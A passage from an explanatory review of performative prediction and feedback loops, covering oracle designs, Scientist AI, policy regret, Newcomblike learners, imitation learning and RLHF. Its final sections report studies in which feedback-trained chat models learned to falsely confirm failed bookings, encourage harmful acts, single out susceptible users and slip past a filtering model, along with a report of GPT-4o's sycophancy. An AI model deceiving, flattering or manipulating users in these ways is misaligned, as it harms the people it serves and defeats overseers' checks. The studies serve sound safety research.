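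The list limits the damage but leaves the incentive in place. Suppose the bank oracle may answer only 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. If nobody read the answer, 0.3 would score best, because it is closest to 0.35. But when depositors read the answer, 0.5 scores best and leads to runs at 60 per cent of banks, compared with 90 per cent without the restriction. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking a question only if publishing the answer doesn't change which answer on the list scores best, a condition this forecast fails.

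The design can handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle can't, including questions about what people should do. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could support the project that the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The funder doesn't have to define success in advance. The oracle's answer is supposed to influence which project gets funded, so the funder has to see it.

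Combining answers that are each safe may produce a dangerous message. Suppose designers consider messages of up to five bits safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. If nobody can score the first half before reading the second, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. The designers must therefore be able to score each half separately, and each oracle must optimize only for its next reward.

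### Recording the forecast and learning the response

A counterfactual oracle that hides 1 per cent of its answers learns nothing from the other 99 per cent of outcomes. The second repair uses those outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes recording each published prediction alongside the person's features and the outcome. Developers then train a second model to estimate the outcome from the features and the prediction. In principle, they can test a new predictor before release by entering its predictions into the second model.

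The recorded prediction matters because outcome rates observed under one predictor may not hold under another. Suppose a forecaster has always published a 0.35 chance of a run and sees runs at 51 per cent of banks. A model that ignores the forecast learns a probability of 0.51. If the forecaster switches to 0.75, the true chance rises to 0.75 and the model's estimate is 0.24 too low, which is the slope of the response (0.6) times the change in the forecast (0.4).

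But recording the prediction isn't always enough. If every bank received the same forecast, the records fit a response of 0.3 + 0.6p, a constant 0.51, or 0.16 + p equally well. Different banks usually get different forecasts, but a deterministic predictor always gives the same forecast to banks with the same features. The data then don't show whether a bank failed because of its features or because of the forecast based on them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of such data can settle this. They describe three situations in which it becomes possible:

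- **Random variation.** The predictor adds noise, so similar people receive different predictions. Developers can then learn about any new prediction that had some chance of occurring under the old predictor.
- **A predictor more complex than the direct relationship.** Suppose outcomes depend directly on a feature x only in a straight line, but the predictor also uses x². Any curve in the outcomes must then come from people's response to the prediction. If the outcomes curve 60 per cent as much as the predictions, the response has a slope of 0.6.
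- **Predictions in categories.** A small change in x may move someone from "moderate risk" to "high risk". If everything else changes smoothly, a jump in outcomes at that point shows the label's effect, as in the Wisconsin comparison of pupils near the cutoffs.

Random variation requires the fewest assumptions, but the forecaster has to publish some forecasts it believes are wrong. Suppose it publishes 0.3 for 500 similar banks and 0.4 for another 500, and runs occur at about 48 and 54 per cent of them. This gives a slope of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.32. Publishing 0.2 and 0.5 instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.10, but the forecasts would be more misleading. With loans, randomising predictions would mean randomising interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out.

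The other two routes need assumptions that developers can't fully check against the data. If outcomes depend directly on x², for example, the developers would mistake that effect for a response to the prediction. Even when the predictions are categories, conclusions about people far from a cutoff require the label to have the same effect on everyone, whatever their features.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on US Census income data, to which they added an invented response to predictions. When the predictor was deterministic and no more complex than the direct relationship, including the prediction as an input made the second model worse, because it attributed the whole effect of the features to the prediction. In each of the three favourable situations, the second model did about as well as a model trained on data from the new predictor, and even a little noise in the predictions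 was enough to achieve this. These results confirm that the method works under its assumptions, but because the response was invented, they don't show how real people respond.

Bank runs would fit those assumptions poorly. The method assumes that each outcome responds only to the prediction about that person or bank, but a forecast about one bank may cause depositors at another to panic. It also assumes that predictions don't change people's features, so it covers a prediction's influence on its own outcome but not on later data.

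### What a system can do with the response

A forecaster that knows the response function can calculate the honest fixed point without years of retraining. It can also find the forecast with the best accuracy score, or the one that leads to the fewest runs. Which one it publishes depends on its objective, or on whoever chooses the forecast.

A counterfactual oracle that maximises its reward has no incentive to influence its readers. The second repair gives up this protection, because a system with an accurate model of readers' responses has what it needs to steer them. If developers then optimise the published forecast for accuracy, they may reveal what Krueger and colleagues would call a hidden incentive to do so. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues present the method as a way to design predictors as well as evaluate them. Hudson's joint scoring rules remove the incentive to steer readers in some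 decisions, but they need competing forecasters and a clear list of actions.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero are developing Scientist AI, a proposal that combines parts of both repairs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares it to earlier oracle designs, including Armstrong and O'Rourke's. The system would estimate probabilities from causal theories of the world. Given those theories, each question would have one correct probability, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. But if people react to the answer, there may be several answers that would be correct once published, or none.

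*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the first repair's separation between training and the effects of published answers, but without hiding answers at random. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and nothing in training may reward or select it for what its answers cause after release. This rules out even choosing between saved versions of the model by their accuracy in use. The outcomes of published answers can be used only as part of a larger dataset for a later training run.

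By itself, that last rule would allow the same drift as yearly retraining. But Bengio and colleagues also adopt the second repair by requiring the predictor to answer questions such as "How likely is a run if we publish 0.5?" It must treat the published figure as an intervention, which can change the future but provides no evidence about the past. A high forecast from an expert normally suggests that a bank is already weak, but if someone simply sets the forecast to a high figure, that figure should affect the prediction only through the public's reaction.

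A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a figure q that the predictor would still give if q were published. For the bank, that figure is 0.75. For depositors who panic at moderate forecasts, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all qualify, and the scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. If the criterion is to avoid runs, it publishes 0.1. If no figure qualifies, it can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. In the earlier example where the government rescues any bank with a forecast of at least 0.5, that figure is 0.5, although the true chance is then only 0.1.

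The scaffold can also withhold an answer. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm with and without publication, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Publishing 0.75 for the bank raises the log-odds of a run by about 1.7. If the designers had specified a run as the harm and set a threshold of 1, the scaffold would publish no forecast, and the chance of a run would stay at 0.35.

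Bengio and colleagues give an example of why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step. If the published chance of moving up is between 25 and 75 per cent, it becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster could stay perfectly calibrated while steering the number towards 10, by announcing 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above.

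To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry condition. Nothing in their example distinguishes up from down except the starting point, zero. A predictor with no preference about the outcome must therefore give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it gives 75 per cent at 5, it must give 25 per cent at −5, which pushes the number away from 10. They acknowledge that the condition doesn't prevent steering towards zero, which is already symmetrical. They require the training process to satisfy a version of this condition, but say compliance is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

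They also prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small when a harm requires many coordinated errors, but neither can be computed directly in practice. The proof does not cover misuse or isolated mistakes, and the paper reports no trained system. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one safeguard to combine with independent checks and operational controls.

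The problem Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified also remains, since a fixed dataset may contain too little variation in published forecasts to show how depositors respond. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. These would teach the predictor that forecasts can have effects, but not how strongly a particular public will react. An accurate Bayesian predictor should at least report that uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues also leave for future work whether their guarantee holds when several such predictors interact, as the two companies' oracles did when they drifted to 0.74.

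## Bandits, reinforcement learners and imitators in settings that react to them

A learner that picks front pages or steers a car affects the world every time it acts, whereas a forecaster does so only if someone reads the forecast. Designers usually allow for some of this influence, but they often assume that something else stays fixed, such as the reward from each option, how others respond to an action, or which situations the learner will meet.

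### Low regret at a high cost

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options. After each choice it sees the cost of the option it picked, but not what the others would have cost. Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, which compares the learner's total cost with that of the best single option. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the cost in round t after the choices x₁ to xₜ. Averaged over any randomness in the choices, the regret over T rounds is

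Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

The second sum replaces only the current choice with y and keeps the learner's earlier choices, so it leaves out how the world would have reacted if the learner had chosen y all along.

Suppose a news site chooses each day between a sensational front page (A) and a sober one (B). The cost is the share of visitors who leave without reading anything, and it depends on yesterday's front page as well as today's:

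| | Cost of A today | Cost of B today |
|---|---|---|
| A yesterday | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B yesterday | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A site that always chooses A has a loss of 0.8 a day. Under the conditions on those days, B would have had a loss of 0.9, so the site has no regret. But if the site had always chosen B, its loss would have been only 0.2 a day, and its regret doesn't reflect this difference of 0.6.

A low-regret algorithm would move away from B, the better option. Whatever the site did yesterday, A's cost today is 0.1 lower than B's, so every choice of B adds 0.1 to the regret. To keep its average regret near zero, the algorithm has to choose B less and less often. The site's average cost is about 0.8 − 0.6q, where q is the share of days on which it chooses B, so choosing B less often lowers the regret but raises the average cost. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test has the same structure,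 with B as cooperation.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that ordinary regret uses an impossible comparison, in which the world reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. They propose policy regret instead:

Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Policy regret compares the learner's results with those it would have had by choosing y from the start, including how the world would have reacted. The site that always chooses A has a policy regret of 0.6 a day, and the one that always chooses B has none.

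An algorithm could also exploit its influence to keep its regret low. Arora and colleagues imagine one that finds an action after which every option has the maximum loss, then keeps repeating that action. Its regret stops growing, even though it performs as badly as possible, because every alternative has the same loss.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that in some settings any sequence of choices with low regret has high policy regret, and any with low policy regret has high regret. The news site is such a setting. Arora and colleagues expect less conflict between the two measures when the other side is also a learner with its own interests. If both players use low-regret algorithms that barely react to the last few moves, both also have low policy regret. However, this result covers only reactions to a limited number of recent moves, so it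 could miss a slow change such as an audience losing trust over several years.

### How long the world remembers

No bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. The proof by Arora and colleagues relies on the algorithm having to make its first choice without any information about the environment. Suppose it chooses A first with probability one half, and the loss in every later round is 1 if the first choice was A and 0 if it was B. Its expected total loss is then about half the number of rounds, whatever it chooses later, while always choosing B would have given no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all options have the same loss in any given round.

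The theorem shows that any guarantee needs an assumption about recovery from mistakes, much as reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can eventually return to an earlier state. It doesn't show that mistakes are this hard to recover from in real environments, because the theorem's environment is built around one particular algorithm's first choice.

A repair exists if costs depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices. The algorithm commits to one option for a block of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m. It then learns from the block's average cost as though the block were a single round. For the news site, m is 1, and with blocks of ten days the average costs are:

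| | A for ten days | B for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| After a block of A | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| After a block of B | 0.73 | 0.20 |

B is now cheaper by 0.53 whatever the site did before, so an ordinary low-regret algorithm learns to choose it. Even two-day blocks would be long enough here.

If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the version with blocks is at most

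τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret across blocks, multiplied by the block length. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the world is still reacting to the previous block. The third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn.

For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, ordinary regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. The best block length then grows as T^(1/3) and the policy regret as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the blocks would be 100 rounds long and the policy regret would average 0.01 per round, ten times the average ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method was possible. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, later work proved that no bandit algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in general.

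The algorithm doesn't need to know m, but its guarantee fails if the blocks are too short. If readers took a month to react to a change of style, ten-day blocks could still favour A. The basic definition of policy regret compares the learner only with a site that makes the same choice every day, so it can miss a better strategy that alternates between the options.

### When others can predict the policy

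Reinforcement learning tracks the effects of actions, but people may also react to a learner's policy before it takes any particular action.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. If other drivers don't know which style it is using, they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look better in the records because it causes fewer accidents. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off. Careful driving then takes much longer than the experiment suggested and loses some of its safety benefit.

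Newcomblike decision processes model settings in which rewards and later states can depend directly on the policy as well as on the action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one that always contains a small prize. A predictor that knows the player's policy has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the transparent one.

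In their version, the large prize is worth 10 and the small one 5. If the policy takes only the closed box with probability q, the predictor fills that box with probability q. The expected reward is then 10q for taking one box and 10q + 5 for taking both. Taking both always earns 5 more under the current policy, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5q, which rises from 5 if it always takes both boxes to 10 if it always takes only the closed one.

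Value-based learners, such as Q-learners, choose actions by their estimated rewards. At any value of q, accurate estimates favour taking both boxes, so these learners cannot settle on taking only one. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one where every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative when others expect that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges and that it eventually almost always picks an action with the highest estimate.

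Ratifiable policies resemble the stable models in the theory of retraining, and like them may not achieve the best possible result. The theorem concerns only which policies a learner can settle on, so it doesn't rule out long periods of behaviour like the cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning experiment.

REINFORCE would also learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although it learned to steer the outcome in the bank example. The public in the bank example reacted to the forecast itself, whereas Newcomb's predictor reacts to the policy before the learner acts, so no single action gets credit for a full box.

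### Learners that never settle

If rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who knows the traveller's policy, goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller does. The traveller earns 10 by avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy, with an average reward of 5, and the only ratifiable one.

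A learner that experiments at random only occasionally, as Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners did, cannot converge to an even split. Suppose it stays in Damascus 90 per cent of the time. Death usually goes there too, so staying earns 1 on average and fleeing earns 9. As its estimates adjust, the learner comes to prefer fleeing, Death follows, and the estimates start to reverse. At every stage the average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Even if the learner visits both cities equally often in the long run, it earns far less than the 5 it would get from an even split, because Death responds to its current policy. If it experiments less often, it becomes more predictable and earns even less.

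Another common design, softmax, chooses every action with some randomness but favors actions with higher estimated rewards. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy as long as their randomness decreased slowly.

However, Bell and colleagues construct a three-action game in which softmax learners never converge. The only ratifiable policy chooses all three actions equally often, but near that policy the rewards push the learner away from it. They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

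A learner could avoid taking both boxes by assigning values to whole policies. If it followed each policy long enough for others to react, it would record a value of 10 for always taking one box and 5 for always taking both. Blocks of rounds do the same for the news site. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict reward from a description of the policy, but consider it an open question how practical these are.

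*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on their result. Its agent considers a range of possible environments, including some that depend on its policy, and maximizes its worst-case expected reward across them. The agent handles bandits and small Newcomb-like problems in which the state doesn't change. These are much simpler than the tasks people give to language-model agents.

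### Why an imitator's errors compound

Developers often train a system by having it copy a teacher. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, they record the situations a teacher meets and the actions the teacher takes, then use supervised learning to predict the actions. When the system acts for itself, its own actions determine which situations it meets next, which is a case of later-data influence. One mistake can take it into situations the teacher never met, where it has no examples to follow.

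*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an imitator makes mistakes at an average rate of ε in the situations its teacher encounters, its extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε in the worst case, where each step costs at most 1. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100. Mistakes that did not affect later steps would add only 1.

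What the same error rate costs depends on when the mistakes happen and whether the system can recover:

| Mistakes in the teacher's situations | Effect of a mistake | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent at every step | None on later steps | 1 |
| 1 per cent at every step | Later steps are wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| 1 per cent at every step | All later steps are wrong | 37 |
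| Certain at the first step, none afterwards | All later steps are wrong | 100 |

Ross and colleagues report the formula behind the figure of 29. It applies to a system that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training, the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the system's own prediction. The last row reaches the worst case because a system that is certain to make one mistake in 100 steps still has an average error rate of 1 per cent.

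### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose collecting examples in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recorded actions.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and the teacher gives the correct action for each situation it reaches.
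3. Developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat the last two steps, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

The guarantee depends on u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, the extra loss of the best policy is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any one policy could achieve on all the situations collected. If u is 1 and ε is 1 per cent, uTε is 1 for a 100-step task. If even the teacher can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

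The proof needs only ordinary regret, even though the learner's behaviour changes its data. Low regret means that the learner's policies do nearly as well, on average, as the best single policy on the same situations. If one policy could match the teacher in all those situations, the learner's error must also be low. The news site had no comparably good option, since even the better one had a loss of 0.8 on the observed days.

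In an experiment with the racing game Super Tux Kart, the learner steered from screen images on a track where the kart could fall off the edge. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

A similar problem occurred in Super Mario Bros. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger provided those examples. The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the system used its prediction of one letter to help read the next. DAgger raised accuracy per letter from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent, and Ross and colleagues note that the previous prediction was only a small part of the input.

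### When demonstrations are enough

DAgger needs a teacher who can respond during training, which may be expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that ordinary demonstrations often work better than the T² result suggests, because longer demonstrations also contain more information, which can lower the error rate. They don't dispute that a given error rate can compound.

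Their analysis uses the chance that a run contains any mistake, instead of counting mistakes step by step. The learner visits the same situations as the teacher until its first mistake, so this chance is the same on the learner's path as on the teacher's. The learner's expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by R, the range of possible total rewards.

Developers can make the chance of any mistake in a run small by training with the logarithmic loss. Added up over a run, this loss measures the probability the learner assigns to the entire demonstration. With n demonstrations, the chance of any mistake in a run falls roughly as 1/n. Training that only counts wrong steps guarantees a similar rate for mistakes *per step*, and for a run of 100 steps that guarantee is a hundred times weaker.

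For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, the theorem limits the loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

8R ln(2N/δ)/n,

where N is the number of policies the learner can choose from. With 1,000 possible policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner loses at most about 8.5 per cent of the reward range with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is the same for runs of 10 steps and 10,000 steps, provided that R and N stay the same. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R grows with the length of the run, so the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

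Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no method that consults the teacher during training can improve on this rate in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't increase the learner's loss relative to the reward range. The text-generation results were largely similar but less clear.

The theorem has three important conditions. One of the available policies must match the teacher exactly. The racing experiment probably failed this condition, because its linear controller could hardly reproduce a human driver. The learner must also use largely the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, DAgger can still need fewer demonstrations. If the teacher's choices are partly random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations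 needed can grow as T², even with a teacher available throughout training.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

Even perfect imitation can fail if the expert knows something the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns from many records of the expert's choices and their results that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

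Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It correctly gives each box a 50 per cent chance of being the expert's choice, and picks one at random. But once its record includes "opened box 1", the model predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, because in its training data that action always came from an expert who knew where the prize was. The correct probability is still 50 per cent, and training on more of the expert's records would not fix the error.

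To avoid it, the model must treat its own action as an intervention. When the model sees the expert act, it should raise the probability of every hypothesis that makes the action more likely. When the model acts without the expert's knowledge, it should skip that update and learn only from what happens next. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction for published forecasts.

Ortega and colleagues show how the error can build up in a bandit problem with five options. The expert chooses the best option 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The best option pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. Suppose the model picks option 3 and gets nothing. That result should divide by three the odds that option 3 is best rather than, say, option 1. But if the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by 60/10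 = 6. The odds therefore double, even though option 3 paid nothing.

In one 20-round run, the model that made this error chose option 3 nineteen times, although it was not the best option and paid out only five times. The model settled on a wrong option in two of its three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best option by the end of each of three other runs. Six runs are too few to measure how often the failure occurs, but the calculation of the odds explains why it happens.

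The same error affects a model that developers ask to act like someone who achieved a good result. Suppose people can either take 0.6 for certain or bet on a fair coin that someone has already tossed and hidden, which pays 1 or nothing. Only people who bet and win get 1, so a model asked for the behaviour that led to 1 bets, as if the request were evidence about how the coin landed. Its average reward is 0.5, which is less than it would get by taking the certain 0.6.

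A language model's input also mixes words it generated with words from people. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. They attribute such exchanges to the model treating its own earlier sentences as evidence about the menu, but this invented conversation is their only illustration. Retraining the model on its own text would reinforce the same mistakes. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the observations already reveal what the expert knew, because the model's own words then add almost no false evidence.

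The repair requires knowing what causes what. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the model had chosen, opening box 1 really would mean the prize was there. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box depend on the player's policy, so a player who ignores this dependence will take both boxes and earn less.

Ortega and colleagues also describe a training method that teaches a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The model predicts the expert's next action, then takes and records its own. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, says what they would have done, and training scores the prediction against that answer. A stop-gradient prevents training from adjusting the model through the action it took. The method resembles DAgger, but it solves a problem that would remain even if the model matched the expert's recorded behaviour perfectly.

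Recordings can't replace the expert in this method. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The developers could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but in that recording the prize was in box 2. Choosing recordings to match the model's actions would therefore bring back the false evidence the method is meant to remove. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to train such a model from recordings alone without assuming anything about what the expert knew.

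## Chat assistants trained on the approval of people they influence

Developers first train a chat assistant to imitate human text, then train it further on what people think of its replies, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF uses approval as a measure of quality, which assumes that a reply doesn't change the person who judges it. But a reply can change what that person believes or wants, or whether they come back with another question.

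### How approval becomes a reward

In the standard method, a paid rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score r, to many such choices. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If raters prefer reply A to reply B 60 per cent of the time, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

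The reward model usually stays fixed during this last step, so the assistant can't influence the raters any further. But the raters chose after reading the replies, so the reward model's scores already reflect any effect the replies had on the raters. If a confident false answer convinced the raters, the reward model will give similar answers high scores.

As with policy gradients in the bank example, the score depends on what happens after an answer is given, so RLHF can reward a reply for influencing the person who scores it.

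### A judge whose preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one, he rates it −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates later ones +100. If showing him none scores 0, a system that maximises only the next rating shows him none. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

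Training on one reply at a time removes this incentive to influence later data, but not the incentive to influence the rating of the reply itself. If Bob gives his rating only after the first conspiracy theory has converted him, that rating is +100, so even a one-step system has an incentive to show him the theory. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF for language models to this case because raters judge replies after reading them.

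Longer training horizons can also discourage influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the site less, so a system that counts later clicks may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence users.

A system could instead keep using the person's original preferences, but a therapy chatbot that learns what a user approves of while he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought may go on encouraging those habits after he would have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if the person would prefer it to having no system at all, under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets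 this condition is to do nothing.

### Recommenders that shift preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already tested the effect of a longer horizon on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). These users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. Users with some preferences also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

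The researchers scored each recommender by the users' preferences at the time of each choice. They then scored the same choices by the users' initial preferences and by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
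| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement because it moved users towards preferences it could easily satisfy. Users ended up choosing things that were worthless by their original standards. The short-term recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

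The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, without direct access to the simulated users. But the penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome. The researchers built the simulation so that the recommender would gain from shifting users' preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders shift preferences.

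### Raters and users

Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach an assistant to treat different people differently, because users judge replies to their own questions, often after telling the assistant a lot about themselves. A paid rater usually judges a reply to someone else's question, and the assistant knows nothing about that rater, so it can learn only what raters approve of on average. Raters who hold their own conversations with the assistant are closer to users in this respect.

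*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

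There were four kinds of conversation, each with one or two replies from the assistant:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved if the assistant encouraged them. It learned to do so.
- **Booking.** The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of it.
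- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky. If they did, they enjoyed it and rated the assistant higher. It learned to leave out the dangers.
- **Politics.** Users gave higher ratings to replies that shared their views. The assistant learned to agree with even extreme ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

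### Finding the susceptible users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, using background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

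Having few susceptible users offers little protection if the model can recognise them. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model can't tell users apart, a harmful reply increases its average reward only if the gain with a susceptible user is more than 0.98/0.02 = 49 times the loss with anyone else. A model that can recognise susceptible users can avoid that loss by giving harmful replies only to them, so the size of the group hardly matters.

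The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When both groups opened with identical messages and no distinguishing notes, the model had to identify susceptible users from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with those users and 20 per cent of conversations with others.

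### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant switched from falsely confirming bookings to discouraging users from making them. The filtering model missed much of this, although its instructions described hiding errors from users as deception.

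Standard tests would not have caught the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users). When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the therapy model remained harmful. Developers would have to examine conversations like those used in training, because a general test may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

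These experiments show what training can produce if some users respond as the researchers assumed. No real users took part, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail or for risks to always turn out well. The users in the therapy and politics tasks already wanted agreement, so the assistant didn't have to change their minds. The assistant clearly influences the person judging it only in the other two tasks, through a false belief in the booking task and through the user's own actions in the advice task.

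Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. This is more direct evidence that training can reward influence over a real judge's beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

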